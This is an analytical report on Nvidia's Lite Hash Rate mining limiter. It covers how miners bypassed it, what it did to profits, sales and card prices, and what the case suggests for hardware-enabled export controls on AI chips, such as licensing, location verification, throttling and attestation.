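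If driver 512.15 had security number 4 and driver 512.95 had 5, a card that had run 512.95 once would have five burnt fuses and would reject 512.15 from then on. The security number is separate from the version number, so this scheme would also work for 466.27 and 470.05, whose version numbers are in the wrong order.

The chip cannot check the driver itself, so it would have to apply the counter to the signed firmware that the driver supplies at start-up. An old driver would include old firmware. The new firmware would also have to reject old drivers, or a miner could try to pair an old driver with the new firmware.

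The table shows what such a counter would have changed if Nvidia had raised the security number in its first ordinary driver after 470.05 and again in 512.95.

| Card | What its owner could do | With a counter |
|---|---|---|
| First RTX 3060 that stayed on 470.05 | Mine at full speed | No change |
| First RTX 3060 with a later driver | Return to 470.05 | Could not return |
| Limited card still on 512.15 in May 2022 | Keep the full bypass | No change |
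| Limited card updated to 512.95 | Return to 512.15 | Could not return |

The counter would have worked against people who updated before learning what the update did, and against gamers who took up mining later. It would not have affected miners who never updated, because their cards would never have burnt a fuse. To stop these miners, Nvidia would have needed drivers that expired, or cards that needed regular authorization from a server to run. Both would have been hard to justify for a gaming card that people expect to work offline for years.

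Rollback protection can also hurt owners who don't mine, because new drivers often have faults and the usual remedy is to reinstall an older version. In *New nvidia driver 522.25*, a thread on the Microsoft Flight Simulator forum, one player got an error message with driver 517.48 and returned to 516.94. The known problems with 522.25 included lower performance in Minecraft on RTX 30 cards and crashes on one Dell laptop, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce Driver Update Promises A Major Performance Lift For DX12 Gaming* (2022). If 522.25 had burnt a fuse to block older drivers, the affected owners would have had to live with these faults until Nvidia fixed them.

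Nvidia could have reduced this problem by raising the security number only in releases that had already proved stable. But waiting would have given miners more time to hear about the change and stop updating. A chip also has a limited number of fuses, so Nvidia could not have used one for every new bypass.

### Who installs a new driver

Nvidia usually got people to update their drivers by offering improvements. Driver 466.27 added support for three new games, including *Resident Evil Village*, and five more monitors. Driver 512.95 improved *Hitman 3*. Burnes (2022) reports in *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver* that Nvidia's drivers had supported more than 80 new games in the previous year, and that driver 522.25 made some existing games up to 24% faster on RTX 30 cards.

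None of this was useful to a mining farm. A farm that kept an old driver mainly gave up security fixes, such as those in Nvidia's version 466.11, and many operators evidently accepted that.

Tom's Hardware expected driver 512.95 to have the most effect on gamers who mined when they weren't playing, since they would miss more game improvements and bug fixes with each driver they skipped. Nvidia had meant the limiter to keep cards away from mining farms and leave them for gamers, but in its last months it mostly restricted mining by gamers who kept their drivers up to date.

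### The removal of October 2022

Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, four weeks after the Merge, in driver 522.25 for Windows and driver 520.56.06 for Linux. Neither the release notes nor Burnes's announcement of the Windows driver mentioned the change. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that a Reddit user noticed it when an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 to 113 MH/s in ethminer, a program with no bypass. The same user found that Ergo's algorithm also ran without a limit. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* cited a video in which a revised RTX 3060 reached 47 MH/s.

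The revised RTX 3060 had a new device ID and probably new fuses, but a new driver brought it to full speed, as driver 470.05 had done for the first version. The fuses and the minimum version had only ensured that the card ran a driver with the limiter.

Nvidia gave no reason for removing the limiter. A reader commenting on Shilov (2022), *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, suggested that Nvidia would have less code to maintain and one less thing that could slow down another program by mistake. Ethereum mining was over, so there was little reason to keep the limiter.

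Miners did not rush to install this driver either. In the Hiveon forum thread *520.56.06 driver*, one complained that a fan ran at 90% when the card was 10°C below its target temperature. Another got better efficiency from a rig of RTX 3070 Tis and found that mining started faster because the program no longer had to work around the limiter. Most cards had little to gain, since the old drivers already allowed a full bypass, but the RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB could now reach the last 10% of their speed. One participant still had several Windows rigs running first-version RTX 3060s on the developer driver of March 2021 and hoped to move them to Linux.

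Nvidia could hardly have brought the limiter back for these cards after releasing driver 522.25. That driver has a valid signature and runs every limited card at full speed, so owners could reinstall it if a later driver restored the limiter.

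## What the limiter did to mining profits, sales and prices

In May 2021 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021) that cards with the limiter should reach gamers "at better prices". That required miners to buy fewer of the cards or offer less for them. At list price the limiter gave them little reason to do either, because even a card running at half speed earned back its cost in a few months. The limiter mattered more at inflated resale prices, but the large fall in card prices came later, when mining revenue was shrinking and the Merge was approaching.

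### How long a card took to pay for itself

A miner deciding whether to buy a card can estimate how many days it will take to earn back its price:

payback in days = P / (fR − E)

P is the card's price, R is its daily revenue at full speed, f is the fraction of full speed at which it runs, and E is its daily electricity cost.

In March 2021, Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. If the card drew 120 watts and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, E was about $0.29 and R about $5.29. At the list price of $329, the payback times are:

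- At full speed: 329 / (5.29 − 0.29) = 66 days
- At 70%: 329 / (3.70 − 0.29) = 96 days
- At 50%: 329 / (2.64 − 0.29) = 140 days

Halving the speed slightly more than doubles the payback time, because the calculation assumes the same electricity bill. A locked card probably drew somewhat less power, which would take a few days off the last figure. A machine that pays for itself in under five months is still a very good purchase, so at this price the limiter only delayed the miner's profit.

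Few people could buy a card at list price, though. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, collected the prices of new Founders Edition cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021. The RTX 3080 sold for an average of $1,661, or 238% of its list price, and could earn $11.75 a day at full speed. Mining paid much less by May 2022, when Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3080 Ti made about $3.50 a day and needed nearly a year to break even, which implies a price of roughly $1,200.

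The table repeats the calculation for these two cards at the same electricity price, using assumed power draws of 230 watts for the RTX 3080 and 300 watts for the RTX 3080 Ti. It treats the $3.50 as profit after electricity costs.

| Card and date | Price | Daily profit at full speed | Payback at full speed | Payback at 70% | Payback at 50% | Days until the Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, 16 March 2021 | $329 | $5.00 | 66 days | 96 days | 140 days | 548 |
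| RTX 3080, 2 September 2021 | $1,661 | $11.20 | 148 days | 216 days | 312 days | 378 |
| RTX 3080 Ti, 7 May 2022 | $1,200 | $3.50 | 343 days | 537 days | 863 days | 131 |

In the second row, the limiter could change a miner's decision. Nobody knew in 2021 when the Merge would happen, but Wilson reports that the Ethereum Foundation expected it in the first half of 2022. An RTX 3080 bought on 2 September 2021 would have paid for itself by late January at full speed and by early April at 70%. At half speed it would have taken until July, after the latest date the Foundation expected. The partial bypass therefore mattered a good deal to anyone paying resale prices, because it moved the payback date to within the expected life of Ethereum mining.

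The calculation leaves out the card's resale value. A miner who expected to sell the RTX 3080 later for $800 had to earn back only $861, which would take 162 days at half speed. The calculation also assumes steady daily revenue, which a cautious buyer would not have relied on.

In Wilson's simple model of card prices, if miners are the highest bidders for a card, its price should settle near what they expect to earn with it. By that reasoning, after accounting for electricity, a miner willing to pay $1,661 for an RTX 3080 at full speed would pay about $1,140 for one at 70% and $790 for one at half speed. Gamers could then outbid miners for limited cards on the resale market. But even $790 is more than the list price of $699, so the same miner would still have bought any limited card a shop offered at list price.

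### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's quarterly reports give the share of new cards that carried the limiter and the revenue from the CMP line, Nvidia's cards for mining. The figures below come from *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Gaming revenue includes sales of chips for game consoles.

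| Quarter ending | GeForce shipments with the limiter | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | Not given | $155 million | $2,760 million |
| 1 August 2021 | Over 80% of RTX 30 cards | $266 million | $3,061 million |
| 31 October 2021 | Nearly all desktop RTX 30 cards | $105 million | $3,221 million |
| 30 January 2022 | Nearly all desktop RTX 30 cards | $24 million | $3,420 million |

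The 80% figure shows that Nvidia put the limiter into new cards quickly. It doesn't show who bought them, and miners were buying cards with the limiter too. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia Posts All-Time High Quarterly Revenue*, took the figure to mean that the vast majority of GeForce cards had ended up with gamers, and TechSpot thought it suggested much the same. Nvidia wrote in its report for the October quarter that it could not tell how much mining affected demand for its chips.

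The CMP figures are more informative, because only miners had a use for these cards. If the limiter had pushed miners away from GeForce, CMP sales should have grown as unlimited GeForce cards became scarce. They grew at first, but sales in the quarter to August 2021 were a third below Nvidia's $400 million forecast. On its earnings call that month, the company blamed reduced mining profitability. Kress expected only a "minimal contribution" from CMP after that, and by January 2022 quarterly CMP revenue was down 91% from its peak.

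Lower mining profits can't fully explain the drop in CMP sales. According to The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*, Ethereum miners' revenue began its long decline in November 2021, after CMP sales had already fallen by 60%. Price probably played a part. The top model, the CMP 170HX, went on sale in October 2021 for $4,300 and reached 164 MH/s, or about $26 per MH/s, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). An RTX 3080 without the limiter cost about $17 per MH/s at Wilson's resale prices, and its owner could later sell it to a gamer. Even at 70% of full speed, an RTX 3080 at that price would have cost $24 per MH/s.

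CMP revenue for the year was $550 million, or 4.4% of what Nvidia earned from gaming. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards during the boom. That estimate isn't limited to Nvidia or to a single year, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that most miners must have kept using ordinary graphics cards.

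### What Kress and the miners said

Kress defended the limiter at a UBS investor conference, which TechRadar's *Nvidia says more graphics cards will make it to gamers in 2022* dates to 6 December 2021. According to ForkLog, Kress said that limited cards were helping gamers, and that miners would not be able to unlock them completely because the cards worked only with Nvidia's own drivers, so large miners would buy specialised cards instead. Kress also said that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners, which makes it hard to see how the company could have known that the limiter was helping.

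The prediction about unlocking held for five months, until the full bypass of May 2022, which worked with Nvidia's own drivers. The prediction about large miners was already proving wrong when Kress spoke. CMP revenue had just fallen from $266 million to $105 million, and it fell again that quarter.

Miners gave a different account in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, which draws on interviews PCMag conducted when limited cards could reach about 70% of full speed. Blake Teeter, a Colorado miner with around 95 cards, about 20 of them limited, called the limiter "pointless". Tim Tarshis had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s and was running them at 70 to 74%. A third miner, Sev, used limited cards to mine an unrestricted coin instead of Ethereum. NiceHash told PCMag that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all".

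These sources are weak evidence for so strong a claim. NiceHash earned its money from miners and had a strong incentive to encourage them. The three individuals all owned limited cards, so they could not speak for anyone the limiter had deterred.

Two of them gave reasons for buying limited cards that are slight evidence in the limiter's favour. Tarshis chose them because more were available, and Sev because resellers had bought up the unlimited ones. Buyers evidently preferred unlimited cards, so the limited ones stayed on sale longer and gamers had a better chance of getting one. Nvidia had intended roughly this, although in these two cases miners bought the cards.

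### Card prices and the approach of the Merge

The most direct test of "better prices" would be to compare limited and unlimited versions of the same model sold in the same week. If miners set the price, the unlimited version should cost more, and the difference would show how much the limiter had reduced their bids. A small difference would mean either that the limiter had little effect on miners or that gamers were setting the price of both versions.

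Wilson's study comes closest to having the right data, but it can't show the limiter's effect because the four Founders Edition models it covers were probably all unlimited, judging by Nvidia's plans of May 2021. The study left out the RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti, partly because they had only just gone on sale and partly because their hash rates were much lower than those of the 3070 and 3080. The limiter caused the lower hash rates, but the paper does not discuss it.

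The study does show that miners influenced some prices. Over 90 days in the summer of 2021, a 1% rise in the price of Ether coincided with a same-day rise of 0.22% in the price of the RTX 3080 and 0.19% in that of the RTX 3060 Ti. These two cards offered the most hash rate for the money. Wilson found no significant link for the RTX 3070 and 3090, which miners had less reason to choose. Even for the RTX 3080, Ether's price explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the card's price.

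When Wilson extended the data to 4 December 2021, the effect shrank to 0.15% for the RTX 3080 and disappeared for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson connects this with the approaching end of mining, which is a reasonable guess, but the change for the RTX 3080 is small enough to be chance.

Without a direct comparison, the next best evidence is how prices moved when the limiter changed and when it didn't. In May 2021 Nvidia extended it to most new cards, just as the price of Ether was falling from a high earlier that month and governments were acting against mining. TechRadar's *Current cryptomining woes mean PC gamers could finally snag a new Nvidia* listed the crackdown, worries in the financial markets about the pandemic, and the limiter as possible reasons for the decline, and prices alone are not enough to separate them.

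The following winter is easier to interpret because the limiter's reach hardly changed. Nearly all of Nvidia's new desktop cards had it from August 2021 to January 2022. Shops were still charging well above list price in December, according to ForkLog, but an index of card prices shared with The Block then fell 40%, from an average of $760 on 5 December 2021 to $453 on 17 April 2022. The limiter can't have caused this, since it was no stricter on most cards in April than in December and miners were getting better at avoiding it. But mining revenue was below its May 2021 record of $2.4 billion and had been falling since November. D'Aria told The Block that demand was shifting away from miners.

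The full bypass of May 2022 was close to the opposite experiment, because it suddenly made most limited cards worth as much to miners as unlimited ones. Prices kept falling, although they should have risen if the limiter had been holding back many buyers. Hashrate Index, a publication on mining markets, noted that card prices declined all summer even while miners' earnings per unit of hash rate recovered.

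But this is weak evidence of the limiter's effect in 2021, because by May 2022 the approaching Merge had made new cards a bad investment at any mining speed. An RTX 3080 Ti bought on 7 May 2022 had 131 days of mining left before the Merge. At $3.50 a day it would have earned about $459, or 38% of its price, and the buyer would have had to recover the rest by reselling the card while other miners were selling theirs.

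Hashrate Index knew of many miners who sold their machines over the summer before the Merge, and it expected only about 16% of Ethereum's mining equipment to move to other coins. By June 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be selling spare cards second-hand and that shipments of graphics chips had fallen 19% in a year. The computer maker Asus had told investors that mining demand was fading and the market was returning to normal. CMP cards were harder to resell because they had no display outputs. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) estimates that miners threw away or resold hundreds of thousands of specialised mining cards after the Merge.

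TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* concluded that the limiter had failed and that only the crash in coin prices and the Merge brought card prices down to a level gamers could accept. The dates fit the explanation for the price drop well, but the limiter's failure is harder to establish, because prices might have been higher still in 2021 if every new card had mined at full speed. The public data can't settle this, because nobody recorded who bought the cards and no published study separates the limiter's effect from the effects of coin prices, chip supply and the expected end of mining.

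### Why Nvidia did it

Nvidia said it wanted to leave GeForce cards for gamers. Sceptics thought the company mainly wanted to charge miners more and avoid competing with their used cards later. One sceptic predicted on Hacker News that the limiter would not change prices at all, because miners were far from the majority of buyers, and thought the real reason concerned what would happen once mining stopped being profitable (comment reposted by a reader under an article by GamingOnLinux, 2021).

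Nvidia's accounts offer some support for the sceptics. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 63.1% to 64.1% in the first quarter of CMP sales. Nvidia attributed the rise to a better mix of data-centre products and the addition of CMP. CMP made up less than 3% of revenue that quarter, so it must have been considerably more profitable than Nvidia's average product to be worth mentioning.

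The official explanation is plausible too. Nvidia was selling every GeForce card it could make and expected shortages to continue into the second half of 2021, so turning some miners away would have cost it nothing in the short run. If the CMP chips really were unfit for GeForce cards, as Nvidia said, each CMP sale brought in extra income from a chip that gamers could not have used, and it might have left one more GeForce card for them to buy.

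The best evidence of Nvidia's motive comes from the previous mining boom. In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors in 2017 how much of its growth in gaming revenue came from mining. Nvidia settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), senior managers had said internally that they wanted to capture demand from miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers. They launched a line of mining cards for that purpose, four years before the limiter.

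The order also points to another advantage of separate products. Nvidia could count its sales of mining cards, but it could not track which gaming cards went to miners, and investors kept asking. Moving miners to their own product would have made gaming revenue look steadier and easier to forecast. But the SEC found that in 2017 Nvidia gave investors the impression that mining had little to do with the growth in gaming, because it reported the mining cards separately and said nothing about miners buying gaming cards.

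Nvidia's managers therefore seem to have had both motives in 2017, and there is no sign that they had dropped either by 2021. Nvidia's removal of the limiter after the Merge doesn't help show which mattered more, because by then hardly any miners were left to compete with gamers for cards or to pay a higher price.

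## How far the case applies to restrictions on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Once a chip is abroad, officials have no reliable way to find out who has it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

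Some researchers therefore want to build the restrictions into the chips, using designs they call hardware-enabled mechanisms. Like an RTX 3060 with the limiter, such a chip would be in a machine owned by someone with a reason to break the rule. But the designs differ from the limiter in what they check and how.

### Two other limits on Nvidia cards

The CMP 170HX, Nvidia's top mining card, has the same chip design as the A100, a data-centre card for AI, but has fewer cores. Nvidia kept the fast memory that miners needed but slowed much of the card's arithmetic, so the card mined at full speed and did most other work badly.

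*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* tested how much of that arithmetic a software change could recover. In single precision, the ordinary number format for graphics and much scientific work, the card performed 0.39 trillion operations per second, about 1/32 of what its cores should deliver. The slowdown affected one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Recompiling the benchmark programs to multiply and add separately raised the speed to about 6.2 trillion operations per second.

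This workaround can't go much further than that. The card has 4,480 cores running at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second, so it can execute at most 6.3 trillion instructions per second. The theoretical maximum of 12.6 trillion operations per second counts each fused instruction as two operations, so a program that avoids fused instructions can reach only half that maximum.

The study reported no known way to recover double precision, a more exact number format that scientists use. With a small language model, the workaround made prompt reading up to 2.3 times as fast, but this was still only 14 to 45% of the study's expected speed for an unrestricted chip. Text generation, which depends more on memory speed, ran at 39 to 78% of its expected speed even before the workaround.

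This limit lasted longer than the mining limiter. The card went on sale in 2021, and the study attributes the workaround to an October 2023 blog post. But people had much less reason to attack this limit. The study estimates that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of these cards, and their owners had bought them for mining. The study doesn't establish where the limit is implemented, but suggests it may be in the firmware of the GSP, one of the chip's controllers, in which case it might not be permanent.

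The RTX 4090, a later gaming card, had a restriction that was easier to remove. Large AI models don't fit on one card, so developers split them across several, which must exchange data constantly. Nvidia's data-centre cards can send data directly to one another, but the RTX 4090 had to pass it through the computer's main processor and memory, which is slower. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia imposed this restriction only in its driver. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp published a modified driver that allowed direct transfers.

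Anyone with an RTX 4090 could then install that driver, and no one had to modify the card's firmware. Gupta and colleagues point out that the driver could make data centres built from gaming cards more effective, and cite reports that Chinese companies were using such cards for AI.

Their main example is Tencent, a Chinese company that didn't need to break a restriction. It trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules, and used efficient software to get more out of them. This resembles how miners stayed just under the limiter's threshold, except that Tencent was using the chips as sold.

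### Checking for a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The idea, called offline licensing, came from earlier reports. Petrie worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update:

1. The regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles.
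2. The chip checks the regulator's signature, its own identity, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops computing until it gets another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, that would last about a week.

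Petrie thought this would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish one type of work from another. It would also remove the weakness that miners exploited first, which was that a mining program could avoid the lock by working in bursts. A meter that counts clock cycles runs down regardless of what the program does.

The permanent record in step 3 is harder. If owners can rewrite the memory that holds it, they can reuse the same licence forever. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, the one-way links that manufacturers also use to block old firmware, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them left. If a chip had 100, used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. In Petrie's basic design, switching a chip off also cancels the rest of its licence, so every restart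 would use up another fuse. Longer licences would save fuses but give a thief more time to use a stolen chip.

A licensing system also moves the difficult judgement from the chip to the regulator, who has to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth. The chip can verify only that a licence is genuine. The smuggler in Malaysia could have applied for licences under the shell company's name, which is why CNAS suggests combining licences with a check on the chip's location.

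### Checking the location

The location check that CNAS favours measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a "ping", and the chip signs its reply with a private key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 kilometres away. In CNAS's example, a server in Australia checks chips sold to Indonesia. If the maximum distance is less than the distance from Australia to China, the chips can't be in China.

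An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so interfering with the connection can only make the chip look further away than it is. That physical limit is a much firmer basis for a restriction than the patterns of memory use that the limiter relied on.

The remaining weakness is the chip's key. If an owner could extract it and copy it to a device near the server, that device could answer while the chip was elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, lists this among the attacks that still need study. It also calls for research on removing an early prototype's assumption that the computer's main processor can be trusted. That assumption is a serious problem if the chip's owner is hostile, because the owner controls the processor, just as miners controlled the computers that ran Nvidia's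 driver.

### Recognising AI work

Other proposals would check what a chip is doing, as the limiter did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to identify AI training from the number of chips involved, how steadily they run near full speed, and how they communicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on users who disguise their work.

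The mining limiter's defeat is a direct warning for restrictions on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to disguise AI training by adding irrelevant calculations or spreading the work over several data centres. Miners did something similar when they paced their programs to stay below the limiter's threshold. Disguising AI training would presumably slow it down too, but miners accepted losing about 30% of their speed because the limiter would otherwise have halved it.

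A classifier could still avoid one of the limiter's problems. Miners could find the threshold by trial and error because the card slowed down whenever they crossed it. If a classifier reported to a regulator and left the chip's speed alone, the chip's users wouldn't get this immediate feedback, though they could practise on a copy of the classifier if they got one.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) wanted a way to reduce a chip's AI performance while it is running, without shutting it off, partly in case an AI system itself becomes a threat. They simulated an A100 and restricted parts of its memory system, including the L2 cache, which holds recently used data and is shared by all the cores.

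The effect depended on what the language model was doing. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of processing a prompt by as much as 80% but hardly affected the speed of generating the answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond mainly slowed generating the answer. The changes took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Six other programs, for tasks such as scientific simulation and graphics, generally slowed down much less, although restricting another kind of memory also slowed one simulation program.

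This proposal is more like the mining limiter than the others are, since it also slows one kind of work and tries to spare the rest. But Ma and colleagues leave the detection to others, suggesting that the chip could classify the work itself or wait for a signed command from a trusted authority. Miners got around the limiter's detection long before they restored full speed, so a chip that classified its own work would need detection that is harder to evade.

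The paper also assumes that nobody can alter the chip and that no software can access the controls. It argues that rewriting a program for the reduced memory would gain little, because the tested programs already adapt well. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test programs written specifically for a throttled chip. On the CMP 170HX, avoiding one slow instruction made single-precision arithmetic 16 times faster. Avoiding the cache would be harder, since most of the data a program uses passes through it.

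Other proposals would limit how many chips can work together. CNAS suggests slowing communication beyond a set number of chips, which would leave smaller jobs unaffected. It also suggests fitting gaming cards with a tamper-resistant version of this limit, so that companies could export them freely without supplying data centres. This is close to Nvidia's aim in 2021, when it tried to sell gaming cards that miners would not want. The driver restriction on the RTX 4090 was a weak version of the limit CNAS suggests.

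### One release or thousands of altered chips

A software bypass can spread to every chip at almost no cost. Bypassing the limiter with driver 470.05 took only a download and some cheap plugs, and the programs of May 2022 required only a download. Petrie therefore considers it most important to prevent attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and is less concerned about attacks that require delicate work on each one.

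Petrie's firmware design must first withstand software attacks. If the manufacturer signs even one flawed release, owners can keep using it on any chip that hasn't yet had a later update. Petrie proposes rollback protection, combined with proof that the owner has used it. The chip would provide this proof through attestation, sending a signed report of its firmware version and the oldest version it will still accept.

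Nvidia's May 2022 fix, driver 512.95, failed because miners could decline to install it. Licensing gives a regulator more leverage because a chip's owner has to keep renewing the licence, and the regulator could refuse to renew it until the chip proved that it was up to date. CNAS lists forcing updates as one of the purposes of licensing.

This works for most flaws but not for one that disables the licence check. A chip unlocked that way no longer needs licences, so its owner has no reason to install the repair. The damage would depend on how many chips people had unlocked before the regulator found out.

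Getting the system onto chips already in use raises the same difficulty. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the first update, or make installation a condition of favourable treatment when they next buy chips. That gives an AI company that wants the next generation of chips a reason to comply, but it would not have swayed a mining farm in 2022 that wanted nothing more from Nvidia. Nor would it sway someone who bought smuggled chips through an intermediary.

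Stronger designs would put the restriction into the chip itself. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each able to verify a licence and block part of the chip's essential circuitry. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on the H100, the AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. But the design has a weakness, Ansari notes, because the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no single protective barrier around them.

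Another design, FlexHEG, puts one security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it supervises everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to strengthen, but the whole system depends on that one processor.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year, but that FlexHEG, a hardware mechanism, would need several years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, any restriction on existing chips would have to rely on firmware or drivers, as the mining limiter did.

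Even when defeating a limit takes physical work, an attacker may not have to do that work on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that someone could divide an AI training run between several permitted groups of chips and alter only a few chips to carry data between the groups. Limits on group size would therefore take less work to defeat than licensing, which an attacker would have to defeat on every chip.

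### Start-up security since the RTX 30 cards

On an RTX 30 card, code in the chip's read-only memory verifies the firmware, which then verifies the programs it loads. The H100, from the Hopper generation, adds a check before the chip starts. A security component called the CEC examines the stored firmware and determines whether the GPU may start from it, according to Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes.

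Besides checking signatures, this component blocks rollback to older firmware and lets Nvidia revoke a signing key, for example after a theft like the one in February 2022. The RTX 30 cards may have had some of these protections too, since Nvidia probably used fuses to keep old firmware off the revised RTX 3060. But Nvidia never made the first RTX 3060s reject driver 470.05.

Hopper chips also support confidential computing, and CNAS expected the same of their successor, Blackwell. This protects a customer who rents a chip in someone else's data centre. The chip keeps data in a protected area and encrypts what it exchanges with the rest of the computer, so the computer's operator can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for attestation:

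1. The chip measures the firmware it is running.
2. It signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the result with the approved version.

A regulator could use the same procedure to check that a chip had its licensing firmware. Nvidia had no comparable way to tell which driver a mining card was using.

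These improvements would have helped Nvidia against some of the miners' methods but not others. Rollback protection can block an old release, but it doesn't stop the owner from altering the driver while it is running, which is probably how the full bypass of May 2022 worked. Stricter firmware checks make no difference if a restriction is only in the driver, as it was on the RTX 4090.

The new features also have gaps when the owner is the attacker. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that the H100 has no protected record of how much it has been used, and that anyone who controls the computer can reset or falsify the chip's counters. It also cites researchers who broke the H100's confidential computing at low cost. Nvidia's stated protections exclude advanced physical attacks. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) concludes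 that manufacturers would have to strengthen such commercial features before governments could rely on them to enforce export controls.

### Finding out about a defeat

Monfared and colleagues looked for a way to learn about a chip without trusting its firmware, its counters or the computer around it. They send the chip a puzzle and time the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with other work. One type of puzzle requires repeated guessing, much like mining. Others use the matrix multiplication that AI depends on, calculations that must run one step at a time, or data that must be in the card's own memory.

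The examiner chooses a minimum rate of completed rounds, and the chip passes if its average time per round is no longer than the inverse of that rate. At a required rate of two rounds per second, for example, the chip must average half a second or less per round. Every puzzle contains fresh random numbers, so the owner cannot prepare answers in advance.

The researchers found that delays can reveal meaningful patterns of use, but they describe the results as indications, not proof. A poor connection or an overheated card could also slow an answer. The puzzles themselves use power and computing time. The method also doesn't restrict what a chip can do. It might show a regulator that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but the regulator would then have to act.

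Miners faced no consequences if they were caught bypassing the limiter. NiceHash announced its full bypass on Twitter, and developers put their names on their programs and charged fees for them. Nvidia could learn of each bypass from the press, but it could not identify the cards involved and had no evident way to penalize their owners. Breaking export controls, by contrast, is a crime in the United States, although prosecutors may struggle to reach a buyer in another country.

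Longview Philanthropy sorts adversaries into three types, following the earlier CNAS report. "Minimal" adversaries, such as most companies, aren't looking for ways to break the rules. "Covert" ones will break them if they expect to get away with it, and "overt" ones don't mind being caught. Longview considers covert adversaries the best target for hardware restrictions, because a good chance of detection may deter them. It doubts the restrictions could stop overt ones.

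By this classification, miners were overt adversaries. The limiter therefore provides little evidence of how a restriction would work on a company that feared losing its supply of chips. It is more relevant to chips already in a country whose government supports evasion.

Ansari argues for a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The standard would allow hardware that can be altered, as long as inspectors could see that someone had altered it. Inspectors would need access to the chips, but in the Malaysian case the smuggler moved them after the inspection.

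### What an attacker stands to gain

An attacker has a financial reason to defeat a restriction if:

V > F / n + C

V is the value of freeing one chip, F is the cost of developing the method, n is the number of chips that share it, and C is the cost of applying it to each chip. For the mining limiter, C was close to zero and n was very large, so even a small V was enough. The full bypass would have earned the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti about $205 between early March 2022 and the Merge, so hardly any miner would have paid for it if each card had needed $300 of skilled work.

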